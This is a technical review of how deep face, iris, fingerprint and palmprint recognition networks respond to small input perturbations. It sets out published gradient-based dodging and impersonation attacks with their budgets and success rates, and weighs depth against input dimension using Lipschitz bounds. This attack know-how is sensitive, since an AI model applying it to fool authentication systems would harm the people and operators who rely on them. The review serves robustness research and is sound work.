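# Robustness of deep biometric recognition networks to small input perturbations: depth, input dimension and how to tell their effects apart

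## How biometric networks compare people, and what a small perturbation does to them

Biometric recognition is the automatic recognition of people from bodily or behavioural traits, such as the face, iris, fingerprint or palm print. People use it to unlock phones, airports use it to check travellers, and some shops use it to take payment. Most modern face systems, and many systems for other traits, rely on a deep neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Engineers fit the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, to large collections of labelled images. These networks match ordinary photographs very accurately, but a small, often invisible change to an image can make them accept the wrong person or reject the right one.

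Researchers disagree about why these networks are sensitive to small perturbations. Some point to the number of layers, some to the number of input pixel values, some to the geometry of high-dimensional data, and some to training. Weighing these explanations requires knowing what the network computes and what counts as a small perturbation.

### From photograph to decision

Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, describe a typical system as a chain of sensor, feature extractor and matcher. The chain runs once at enrolment, when the system stores a person's record, and again at each later recognition attempt. In verification, the system compares the new sample with one stored record, as when a gate checks a traveller against a passport. In identification, it searches the whole database. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) explains that the system does this by comparing the sample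 with every enrolled person, then taking the highest similarity or returning "not recognized".

At the gate, the camera takes a picture of the traveller, and a detector, usually a separate network, finds the face in it. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates, scales and shifts the picture until they sit at standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that alignment raised the ordinary accuracy of the face network FaceNet from 98.87% to 99.63%.

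The recognition network receives only the aligned crop. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used five facial landmarks to produce crops of 112 by 112 pixels, then passed them through a residual network, a standard image architecture in which each block of layers adds a correction to its own input. The output is an embedding of 512 numbers, which the system scales to length one, so every face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere. Many later systems copied this design. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which describes a system for finding missing people in crowds, uses the same five landmarks, crop size and embedding length.

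Deng and colleagues trained their network as a classifier over the people in the training set, about 85,000 of them in one of the datasets. Each person has a centre on the sphere, and the training loss grows with the angle between an embedding and that person's centre. The loss also adds a fixed margin of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to that angle, so training keeps moving the embedding towards the centre until it lies well inside the person's region. Engineers remove the classification layer at test time because the traveller at the gate was never one of the training classes. The remaining network is a function *f* from images to points on the sphere. It doesn't output class labels, so an error can only arise when two points are compared.

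The system scores a new image x against a stored reference image x<sub>r</sub> using either the cosine similarity of their embeddings or the squared distance between them, D(x, x<sub>r</sub>) = ‖f(x) − f(x<sub>r</sub>)‖². For embeddings of length one, D = 2 − 2 × cosine, so the two scores carry the same information. The system accepts the pair as one person if the similarity exceeds a threshold, or equivalently if the distance falls below a corresponding threshold. These thresholds can differ widely between systems of the same design. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of face networks under attack, sets the threshold for a public ArcFace network at a squared distance of 1.432, which is a cosine of 0.284. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* requires a cosine of 0.72 from its own ArcFace embeddings.

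The threshold determines the error rates. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measures them. The false accept rate is the fraction of pairs of photographs of different people that score at or above the threshold. The genuine accept rate is the same fraction for pairs of photographs of the same person. (NIST uses "false match rate" and, for the genuine pairs that fail, "false non-match rate", because the ISO standard reserves "accept" and "reject" for transactions that may include several attempts.) A stricter threshold lowers both accept rates, so neither means much alone. NIST's face verification tests use a default false accept rate of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, at that setting, an algorithm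 ranked just above the middle of more than 350 missed 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs, a genuine accept rate of 98.92%.

### The iris pipeline

The iris is a ring of tissue whose width changes as the pupil opens and closes, and an iris recognition system has to account for this. *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (Karakosta, Alhedaithy and Knottenbelt, 2026) uses a classical pipeline with a modern first stage. A convolutional network, which scans the image with small learned filters, segments the image by marking the pixels that belong to the iris and excluding eyelids, lashes and the white of the eye. The software then unwraps the ring into a rectangle of 512 by 64 samples, with angle along one side and distance from the pupil along the other, so that wide and narrow pupils give comparable images.

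The remaining steps differ from ArcFace's. Fixed wave-shaped filters, called Gabor filters, measure the local texture at two scales, and the software reduces each response to two bits that record the quadrant of its phase. Downsampling then gives a 16,384-bit code, with a mask that marks unreliable bits. The comparison score is the Hamming distance, the fraction of valid bits on which two codes disagree. The software repeats the comparison at shifts of up to 15 columns either way to allow for a tilted head. On images of 1,000 people, codes from the same eye differed on average in 23.9% of their bits and codes from different people in 45.4%. The threshold of 0.35 lies between these averages.

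Other iris systems replace the fixed filters with a network that produces a learned code, much as a face network does. It is not settled whether such a network still needs the unwrapping. *ThirdEye* (2019) presents a learned system without it, and *Resist* (2020) uses ThirdEye networks both with and without it, which turn an iris into 2,048 numbers. *DeepIrisNet2* (2019) compares two versions of one network and finds that training on unwrapped images converges faster and gives slightly better accuracy. Some fingerprint systems likewise use handcrafted features, such as the positions of ridge endings and forks, while others use learned ones.

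### Two goals, and the size of a change

An attack on any of these systems has one of two goals. In dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, someone changes an image so that the system no longer recognises its subject. In impersonation, the change makes the system accept the image as a chosen other person. Dodging succeeds when the score for a genuine pair crosses the threshold and the system rejects the match, while impersonation succeeds when the score for two different people crosses it and the system accepts them as the same person. Which needs the larger change depends partly on where the threshold lies between the two groups of scores.

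Depth (L) is the number of successive layers in a network, and width is the number of channels or units in a layer. Input dimension (d) is the number of values the network receives. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632. The length of the embedding, 512, is a separate quantity. Depth and input dimension can vary independently. For example, Deng and colleagues used residual networks of 50 and 100 layers on crops of the same size. Karakosta and colleagues' unwrapped greyscale iris image has 32,768 values, nearly as many as the colour face crop.

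The size of a perturbation needs a measure too. Write η for the list of d changes, one for each input value, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change in the list. The l2 norm is the total length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation budget ε sets a ceiling on one or the other. A common l-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, about 3% of the range. If every value in the face crop moves by that amount, the l2 length is

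(8/255) × √37,632 ≈ 0.0314 × 194 ≈ 6.1.

An l2 budget of 6.1 would also allow 37 of the 37,632 values to change from black to full brightness while the rest stayed the same, which would look like scattered coloured specks. The two norms therefore permit different sets of images, even when one perturbation is at the limit of both. Yang and colleagues divide the l2 length by √d, which gives a typical change per value and lets them compare networks with different input sizes.

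### Following the gradient

The efficient way to spend a budget is to find out which changes matter. The input gradient, ∇<sub>x</sub>D, lists how fast the distance D changes with each of the d input values. For embeddings it has an instructive form:

∇<sub>x</sub>D(x, x<sub>r</sub>) = 2 J(x)ᵀ (f(x) − f(x<sub>r</sub>)),

where J(x) is the table of rates at which each embedding number responds to each input value. The gradient depends on the sensitivity of the network, through J, and also on the pair, through the gap between the two embeddings. If both images are identical the gap is zero and so is the gradient, which is why the robustness of a face network is a property of pairs and not of single pictures. A binary iris code interrupts the calculation altogether. The step that turns a filter response into a bit is flat except at the jump, so its derivative gives no direction to follow.

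Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a one-step attack on ordinary classifiers, which moves every input value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the classification loss. Face networks have no class scores at test time, so Yang and colleagues put the embedding distance in place of the loss. For dodging, the perturbed image is

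x′ = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>D(x, x<sub>r</sub>)).

Impersonation uses a minus sign. The formula treats the network as if it were a straight-line function over the whole step. An iterative attack makes a weaker assumption: it takes several short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one,

x<sub>t+1</sub> = clip<sub>x,ε</sub>( x<sub>t</sub> + α · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>D(x<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>r</sub>)) ),

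where "clip" returns any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image to the edge of the budget.

Yang and colleagues measured both dodging and impersonation on the public ArcFace network, using pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of news photographs. They searched for the minimum perturbation, the smallest budget at which the decision flipped. For dodging, the median was 1.97 steps out of 255 with the one-step attack and 1.53 with twenty iterations. For impersonation, it was 1.42 and 1.20. The gap between the methods shows that a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. But the one-step medians are still small, so the straight-line approximation captures much of the effect on this network. These results are white-box, meaning the attack used the network's own weights and gradients. A black-box attack works without that access and may, for instance,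 compute the perturbation on a substitute network in the hope that it also works on the target.

### Why random noise is a different test

A camera sensor also changes every pixel a little, but face recognition still works. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain the contrast, and the model is simple enough to work out in full for the face crop.

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 37,632 input values, and that all the weights have the same size m, some positive and some negative. Change every value by 8/255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up and the score moves by (8/255) × m × 37,632. If a coin toss decides each sign, the contributions mostly cancel. The average movement is then zero, and the typical movement (its root mean square) is (8/255) × m × √37,632. The aligned change therefore moves the score √37,632, or about 194,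 times as far as the random one typically does. Both perturbations have the same l-infinity size and the same l2 length of 6.1, and differ only in their signs.

Given this factor of 194, random signs would have to shift each value by 194 × 8/255, about six times the entire range from black to full brightness, to move the score as far as the aligned change typically does. Conversely, an aligned change of one twenty-fourth of a step per value would match the typical effect of random noise at eight steps, and an ordinary image file cannot store a difference that small.

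For a perturbation that changes every value by the same amount, the ratio is largest when the weights are equal. If nine tenths of the weights were zero and the rest were equal, it would fall to √3,763, about 61. Under an l2 budget, the attacker can put more of the change where the weights are large, so the ratio is 194 however the weights are spread. The example does not show that a network with a larger input is easier to fool, because it compares two perturbations of one model and does not address how the weights change as d grows.

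*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the square-root relation for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to nonlinear classifiers, such as real networks, provided that the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the decision flips, curves only slightly. Random noise then has to be roughly √d times as long as the minimum adversarial perturbation before it changes the decision. Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can search for the worst change, but only within k randomly chosen directions. The factor then drops to √(d/k). With 1% of the directions, 376 for the face crop, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum. The theorem covers two-way decisions such as accepting or rejecting an image against a fixed reference. However, they checked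 their estimates on general image classifiers, so the curvature condition remains an assumption for face networks.

Experiments on general classifiers also find that random perturbations cause far fewer errors than adversarial ones. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tested 2,000 random perturbations on each image. Even when these were five times as long as a known adversarial perturbation, typically fewer than 5% of images had even one that caused an error. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave almost no protection against one-step adversarial attacks on networks that classify handwritten digits. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, and a network trained on images with random changes of plus or minus ε at each pixel misclassified 86.2%. Adversarial training, which uses perturbations computed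 to raise the loss, cut the figure to 17.9%.

There is less direct evidence from face networks. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) tests a face network designed to resist attack, adding uniform noise of up to 10/255 to every pixel of the input. The area under the curve of genuine accepts against false accepts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.978 to 0.965. This loss is small, but the measure averages over all thresholds and could hide a larger loss at the strict threshold of a border gate.

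Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, tested ArcFace with random noise of a fixed length, 10,000 samples at a time, confining the noise in turn to the bottom, middle and top of the face. The similarity score changed much less for one of these regions than for the other two. They used only two pairs of photographs, so the result is only illustrative, but it fits the linear picture, in which a real network weights its inputs unequally and the effect of noise depends on where it falls as well as on its length.

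Trying many random patterns does little to close the gap between random and aligned changes. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* also considers an intruder who draws 1,000 random patterns and keeps the one that brings the embedding closest to the target. In the linear example, the best of 1,000 random patterns over the whole crop would move the score a little over three times as far as a typical one, and the aligned change would move it about sixty times as far as that best pattern.

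## Attacks and noise tests on face, iris, fingerprint and palmprint networks

Researchers developed most attack methods on classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A biometric system instead compares two embeddings and applies a threshold, so it was not obvious that the same attacks would work on it, or work equally well on faces, irises and fingerprints. Researchers have tested face recognition the longest.

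### Attacks on face networks

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, asked whether a system that compares embeddings resists attack better than a classifier. They built three recognition systems on the public VGG Face network. The first was the original classifier, which assigns each photograph to one of 2,622 people. For the other two, they removed the classification layer, averaged up to 50 embeddings of each person into a stored template, and compared new photographs with the templates by Euclidean or cosine distance. They set both distance thresholds to give a false accept rate of 0.1%.

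Rozsa and colleagues used twelve attackers, six from the training data and six from outside it, and tried to make one photograph of each pass as every other person in the dataset. Their white-box method follows the gradient of the distance between the photograph's embedding and the target's template. Each iteration changes each input value by at most one step out of 255, and the attack stops when the system accepts the image or after 500 iterations. They set no fixed limit on the total change, but measured how similar the final image looked to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical.

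Comparing embeddings gave no protection against the attack, which succeeded against about 98.4% of targets on the classifier and all targets on the two distance-based systems. The changes it needed were also less visible on the distance-based systems. For the six outsiders, the average similarity to the original photograph was 0.983 on the classifier and 0.992 on the cosine system. The cosine system was also the more accurate of the two distance-based systems on ordinary photographs.

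All three systems share the same layers, weights and input size, so neither depth nor input dimension can explain the difference. The decision rule probably explains some of it. To fool the classifier, an image must score higher for the target than for all 2,621 other people, whereas to fool a distance-based system it only has to cross one threshold. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, an unaltered photograph of a stranger already matches two or three of the 2,622 templates on average. A stricter threshold would have made the attack harder. Rozsa and colleagues expected it to still work, but left open whether the changes would stay invisible.

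That attack needed the network's gradients. *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) tested an attacker who has gradients for only one network. It trained a generator network to produce small changes that defeat the face network FaceNet, then used the generated images on four other systems. Kilany and Mahfouz call this a semi-white-box attack, because the attacker needs a network's internals only during training. The face crops had 76,800 input values, and the training penalised any dodging change with an l2 length above 3.0. A change of exactly that length would average about 2.8/255 per value.

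At a false accept rate of 0.1%, dodging succeeded in 99.7% of comparisons on FaceNet, 97.2% on another public network, SphereFace, and 64.5% on ArcFace. On two commercial systems, it succeeded in 83.0% and 60.7%. Impersonation succeeded in only 20% to 24% of comparisons on each of the five systems, even though Deb and colleagues allowed it a perturbation with an l2 length of 8.0.

A more recent competition is consistent with these results. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations on ArcFace and used them against networks that the entrants had built to resist attack. The winning team put a Gaussian blur in front of a FaceNet model to remove fine detail. On clean images, its equal error rate, the error at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common, was 4.1%. An iterative gradient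 attack that averages over several brightness scales of the image achieved dodging in 14.0% of attempts and impersonation in 6.1%. A second gradient attack, which concentrates its changes in local regions, raised these rates to 40.6% and 19.8%. A visible grid of black lines over the face defeated the same system in 71.1% of attempts.

Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging is generally easier than impersonation, and three of the four submissions fit that conclusion. The fourth, which used adversarial training, showed the reverse. However, its equal error rate on clean images was 39.2%, not far from guessing, so its results under attack are weak evidence about adversarial training.

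In white-box tests of ArcFace, by contrast, Yang and colleagues found that impersonation needed a smaller median change than evasion. The two findings can both be true. An attacker with full access to a network only has to reach the match threshold, and how far away that is depends on where the operator set it. An attacker who works on a substitute network also needs the change to work on the target. This is harder for impersonation, because both networks must place the chosen stranger in a similar position, whereas an embedding can move away from its owner in many directions.

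### Blur, noise and compression

The winning team's blur removed some of the perturbation, but a stronger blur also removes facial detail. Karahan, Kılınç Yıldırım and colleagues (2016) had already found in *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?* that blur, noise and occlusion sharply reduce identification accuracy on three networks, while colour distortion does little harm. Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017) extended the work to verification and to a fourth network in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*. Their design is useful here because they trained all four networks from scratch on the same 1.8 million photographs.

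They tested the networks on 6,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, degrading one photograph in each pair and leaving the other alone. The networks differed in depth, size and input:

| Network | Layers | Input values | Weights (millions) | Accuracy under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 7 | 150,528 | 58.3 | Intermediate |
| SqueezeNet | 12 | 150,528 | 3.8 | Intermediate, close to AlexNet |
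| VGG-Face | 15 | 150,528 | 117.5 | Best |
| GoogLeNet | 37 | 268,203 | 21.6 | Worst |

GoogLeNet also lost accuracy fastest under blur. It is both the deepest network and the one with the largest input, so either property could explain its poor result. The other three networks share one input size, and the deepest of them, VGG-Face, did best under noise. That counts against a simple rule that more layers mean more fragility, although VGG-Face also has by far the most weights. The ranking also changed with the type of damage, as GoogLeNet was the least affected when Grm and colleagues blacked out parts of the face.

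JPEG compression hardly affected accuracy until the lowest quality setting, which turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into a single colour. Accuracy also stayed above 90% with more than 60% of the contrast removed.

The noise in these tests was far larger than an adversarial perturbation. Its standard deviation ranged from 20 to 200 steps out of 255, while Yang and colleagues' iterative attacks on ArcFace needed a median of about 1.5 steps or less. The noise was also random rather than aligned with the gradient, so a network's rank under noise is weak evidence of its rank under attack.

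### Attacks on iris codes

Iris recognition allows a test that face recognition does not, because many iris systems encode the iris with fixed Gabor filters instead of a deep network. The filters produce binary codes with no usable gradient, so a gradient attack cannot work on them directly.

Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems*, got round this by training a network to imitate the filters. OSIRIS, an open-source iris system, turns an unwrapped image of 64 by 512 pixels into a code of 196,608 bits. Soleymani and colleagues trained a ten-layer network on 10,000 iris images to produce the same codes, with an error rate below 2%. Unlike OSIRIS, this network has usable gradients, which they used to alter an image in small steps until its code differed from the original in more than 32% of its bits, the threshold at which the false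 accept rate is about one in a million.

The test used 3,040 images of 231 people. Each iteration changed a pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so no pixel could move by more than 13 levels on the 0–255 scale in 50 iterations. Within that limit, 57.3% of dodging attempts and 49.5% of impersonation attempts succeeded. After 100 iterations, with a limit of about 26 levels, 98.1% and 95.3% had succeeded. The paper also reports that a successful dodging attack took 27 iterations on average, which would put the largest change at 7 levels. That average is inconsistent with the success rates, which imply an average of at least 40 iterations, since only 15.7% of attempts had succeeded by iteration 30.

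Judging by attack success rates, the iris code withstood several times the change that defeated ArcFace in Yang and colleagues' tests. The two inputs are nearly the same size (32,768 and 37,632 values), so input dimension alone would not predict such a gap. But the thresholds and attacks also differed, and these ceilings on the change are not minimum perturbations, because a pixel can move up in one iteration and back down in the next.

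### Can a perturbation defeat a code without a deep network?

The arithmetic of a filter suggests that it can. Each bit of the code is the sign of a weighted sum of pixels,

b = sign(Σ w<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub>).

If every pixel may change by up to ε, an attacker can shift the sum by up to ε × Σ|w<sub>i</sub>|, and can flip the bit whenever the original sum is closer to zero than that. The square-root advantage of aligned over random changes applies here too, even though the filter is a single fixed, untrained layer. For a filter that covers 225 pixels with equal weights, the advantage is a factor of 15.

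Defeating the system requires flipping tens of thousands of bits, although any single bit is easy to flip. The OSIRIS code has six bits for every pixel, and neighbouring filters overlap, so a change that helps to flip one bit may keep another from flipping. Natural variation helps the attacker somewhat. In Karakosta and colleagues' iris system, two codes from the same eye already differed in 23.9% of their bits on average, so an attack has to add much less difference to reach a threshold between 30% and 40%.

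Depth is therefore not necessary for this kind of sensitivity, though it may still make it worse. The experiment by Soleymani and colleagues supports this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. As they describe it, the code they compare with the stored OSIRIS code comes from the substitute network, not from OSIRIS itself. The substitute agrees with OSIRIS on more than 98% of bits for ordinary images, but an attack searches for unusual images and may have found some on which the two disagree.

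A second paper by Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues, *Defending Against Adversarial Iris Examples Using Wavelet Decomposition* (2019), comes closer to a direct test. They again computed perturbations on a substitute model, but their classifier compared codes from OSIRIS. They did not report how many perturbed images crossed the OSIRIS threshold, because they were studying how to detect such images.

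Their detector splits the iris image into 16 frequency bands, from coarse structure to fine detail. Each band has a small network, trained on clean images, that reconstructs it. The detector discards the bands with unusually large reconstruction errors, rebuilds the image and runs recognition again. If the recognised identity changes, it flags the image as an attack. The best version scored 81.7% against a one-step attack and 77.6% against an iterative one, while the best of five earlier defences scored 57.1% and 53.3%. The result suggests that the perturbations leave unusual traces in particular bands, and that recognition can work without those bands. But the attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and an attacker who knew of it could try to keep the changes out of the bands it discards.

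Some newer iris work studies a related task instead of identification. Sneh and Agarwal (2025), in *On the Robustness of Iris Presentation Attack Detectors*, tested networks that detect patterned contact lenses. A one-step attack with a budget of 0.01, about 2.6 on the 0–255 pixel scale, barely affected most of them. On one dataset, it raised the equal error rate of a vision transformer, a network that processes the image as a set of small tiles, from 0% to 0.9%. An iterative attack with the same nominal budget raised it to 35.6%, and ordinary image noise raised it to 61.4%. Testing only the one-step attack would have made this detector look almost immune. Sneh and Agarwal also note that nobody has established how the earlier iris attack affects such detectors.

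### Fingerprint matchers

A fingerprint experiment by Deb and colleagues seems at first to contradict the iris result. They computed perturbations on DeepPrint, a deep network that relies heavily on the texture of the print, and gave the perturbed images to two commercial matchers, VeriFinger and Innovatrics. At a false accept rate of 0.01%, on 2,000 pairs of prints, DeepPrint's genuine accept rate fell from 94.6% to between 30.4% and 68.8%, depending on the attack. The rate for Innovatrics fell only from 97.0% to between 92.7% and 95.5%. VeriFinger's rate fell similarly little, but its four results under attack are identical on two different datasets, which looks like a copying error. The Innovatrics figures are therefore safer to rely on.

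Soleymani and colleagues trained their network to reproduce the output of the system under attack, whereas DeepPrint learned to recognise fingerprints independently, and nothing tied its embeddings to the features that the commercial matchers use. The small losses show that perturbations computed on DeepPrint transfer poorly to those matchers, which might still be vulnerable to an attack computed on a network that closely imitates them.

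The DeepPrint figures may also be only a lower bound on the damage. The one-step attack cut the network's genuine accept rate to 36.2%, while the iterative version of the same method cut it only to 64.2%. A well-tuned iterative attack with an equal budget should do at least as much harm as the one-step attack, so either the budgets differed or the iterations worked badly.

Deb and colleagues then attacked the features that fingerprint matchers rely on, by shifting the points where ridges end or fork and gently warping the print. The genuine accept rate fell to 56.3% for VeriFinger, 41.4% for Innovatrics and 46.4% for DeepPrint. The altered images still look like fingerprints, but moving a ridge changes many pixels by a large amount, so this is not a small perturbation in the l-infinity or l2 sense. VeriFinger had the highest rate on these 2,000 pairs, but DeepPrint did best on a set of 27,000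 pairs, accepting 69.4% of genuine pairs against 37.7% for VeriFinger and 25.7% for Innovatrics. Which matcher looks robust depends on whether the attack disturbs texture or geometry.

### Palmprints and signatures

Visible patches are a separate class of attack because they change a small area by any amount, rather than the whole image slightly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a cross-shaped patch for palms in *CAAP*. It changed the output of seven recognition networks in 91.6% to 98.5% of cases on average, depending on the dataset. They cite only a few earlier studies of digital perturbations of palmprints, including one on images taken under several wavelengths of light, and describe research on this trait as limited.

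There is even less evidence on handwritten signatures. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks in computer vision, describes a study of systems that verify scanned signatures. Errors rose by about 49% under some test conditions, and poor-quality signatures were the most vulnerable. The survey does not make clear whether the error rate rose by 49 percentage points or by about half of its original value.

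### The results side by side

The table lists the main results. "Transfer" means that the attacker computed the perturbation on a different network, and a dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Trait | Input size | Network or system | Budget | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 224 × 224, colour | VGG Face with cosine distance | No fixed budget; up to 500 iterations | Impersonation of every target | Rozsa and colleagues |
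| Face | 160 × 160, colour | FaceNet | Penalty above l2 length 3.0 | Dodging 99.7% | Deb and colleagues |
| Face | 160 × 160, colour | ArcFace (transfer) | Penalty above l2 length 3.0 | Dodging 64.5% | Deb and colleagues |
| Face | – | FaceNet behind a blur (transfer) | Undisclosed to entrants | Dodging 14.0%, impersonation 6.1% | Tremoço and colleagues |
| Face | 224 × 224 or 299 × 299, colour | Four networks | Random noise, 20 to 200 steps of 255 | VGG-Face most accurate, GoogLeNet least | Grm and colleagues |
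| Iris | 64 × 512, grey | Ten-layer imitation of OSIRIS | At most 26 steps of 255 per pixel | Dodging 98.1%, impersonation 95.3% | Soleymani and colleagues |
| Fingerprint | – | DeepPrint | – | Genuine accept rate from 94.6% to 30.4–68.8% | Deb and colleagues |
| Fingerprint | – | Innovatrics (transfer) | – | Genuine accept rate from 97.0% to 92.7–95.5% | Deb and colleagues |
| Palmprint | 128 × 128, grey | Seven networks | Visible patch on about 4% of the image | Wrong identity in 91.6–98.5% of cases | Liu and colleagues |
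| Signature | – | – | – | Errors up by about 49% | *Beyond Vulnerabilities* |

The traits cannbe ranked from these rows because the budgets, thresholds and measures of success differ. The fingerprint rows lack an input size and a budget, the palmprint row has no small whole-image perturbation, and the signature row has little beyond one second-hand figure. The iris row describes an imitation of a filter-based code, so the table has no result for an iris network that learned its own embedding. The most important gap for the dispute over depth and input dimension is that no row, for any trait, comes from an experiment that changed the number of layers while holding the input size and training fixed, or changed the input size while holding the layers fixed.

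## The view that depth makes networks fragile

Each layer of a deep network works on the output of the layer before it. If every layer enlarges a small disturbance even slightly, the enlargements multiply, so a network with more layers could react more strongly to the same change in the image. Most of the support for this view comes from mathematics and experiments on general classifiers. The main biometric evidence is a comparison of four deep face networks with one commercial matcher that does not use deep learning.

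### How a disturbance can grow from layer to layer

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that introduced adversarial examples for deep image classifiers, set out the calculation. Feed two inputs to a layer and compare the distance between the outputs with the distance between the inputs. The largest ratio that any two inputs can produce is the layer's stretch factor, which mathematicians call its Lipschitz constant. If the L layers have stretch factors s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>L</sub>, and h(x) is the output of the last layer, a perturbation η changes that output by at most

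‖h(x + η) − h(x)‖ ≤ s<sub>1</sub> × s<sub>2</sub> × … × s<sub>L</sub> × ‖η‖.

Small differences in the factor per layer have a large effect in a deep network. With a factor of 1.1 at every layer, 20 layers can enlarge a disturbance 6.7 times and 100 layers about 13,800 times. With a factor of 0.9, 100 layers would shrink it to less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size.

An ordinary layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The constants cancel when one output is subtracted from another, and the rectifier never moves two values further apart. The layer's stretch factor is therefore at most the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. For the image classifier AlexNet, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* gives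 upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers with weights, and the product of these bounds is about 790,000. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, gives the product of the layers' largest singular values as the basic upper bound for networks of this kind.

There is some evidence that sensitivity grows with depth in trained networks. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) trained five fully connected networks of different depths, with 64 units in each hidden layer, on a small synthetic dataset modelled on handwritten digits. Beyond two layers, the upper bound on the stretch, the lower bound and the average all rose with depth, roughly following a power law. This is much slower than the exponential growth in the 1.1 example. The lower bound did not show this trend before training, so the growth came at least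 partly from what the networks learned. Outside image recognition, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) found that deeper networks for detecting computer intrusions were more vulnerable at every perturbation budget.

The newest theoretical support concerns batch normalisation, a step that rescales each feature by its typical size across a batch of images. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that attacked iris codes, prove that this step can make sensitivity grow exponentially with depth even when the weight matrices only rotate or reflect the data, without stretching it. Their construction starts from two almost identical batches. In the first, one feature is an exact combination of the others, and in the second, it deviates very slightly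 from that combination. Repeated rotation and rescaling enlarge the deviation until it is as large as everything else in the second batch. The first batch has no deviation to enlarge, so the two outputs end up far apart.

According to the proof, noise should do the most harm when it adds patterns of variation absent from the original image. Soleymani and colleagues confirmed this on three standard sets of small images, where such noise reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise built from the image's own patterns. However, the theorem describes a worst case with specially chosen weights, and its normalisation depends on the batch being processed. A face network in use normally rescales features by fixed averages stored during training, so the mechanism cannot work the same way there. The result shows that limiting each layer's weights does not guarantee a stable network, but the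 sensitivity of a trained face network has to be measured separately.

### Why the product is an upper bound and not a prediction

The product of the layers' stretch factors equals the true stretch only if the disturbance always points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal differences and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a stretch factor of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every difference unchanged. For ten such pairs, the bound is about a million, while the true stretch is still 1.

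Measurements show how large this gap can be. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared the calculated bound for two image classifiers with the largest stretch found in a sample of inputs:

| Network | Calculated upper bound | Largest stretch found |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2,510 | 0.0073 |
| GoogLeNet | 9.67 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.048 |

From AlexNet to the much deeper GoogLeNet, the bound grows by a factor of almost four billion, while the measured stretch grows by a factor of less than seven. The deeper network is still more sensitive, which fits the depth view, but the bound doesn't show how much more. The measured figures are only lower limits, since a targeted search might find inputs with a larger stretch than any in the sample. The bound for a single network also depends on the calculation method and the trained copy. For AlexNet, the figure of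 2,510 is about 1/300 of the product from 2013.

Part of the excess arises because the product holds for any activation function that does not stretch distances, so it does not use the rectifier's specific shape, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains. Tighter results exist for networks with random weights, but they require unrealistic widths. In *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), the lower bound for deep networks applies when the width is at least of the order of dL². For a face crop with d = 37,632 input values and a network with L = 100 layers, that is about 376 million units per layer, ignoring a constant factor.

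A small bound would be more informative than a large one because it would rule out attacks. Yang and colleagues' ArcFace threshold corresponds to a distance of about 1.20. Two photographs of one person with a cosine similarity of 0.6 have embeddings about 0.89 apart, so a dodging attack has to move one embedding by at least 0.30. If the stretch factor of the whole network were 0.049 or less, no perturbation with an l2 length of 6.1 could move it that far. A bound in the thousands or trillions shows neither that an attack exists nor that one is impossible.

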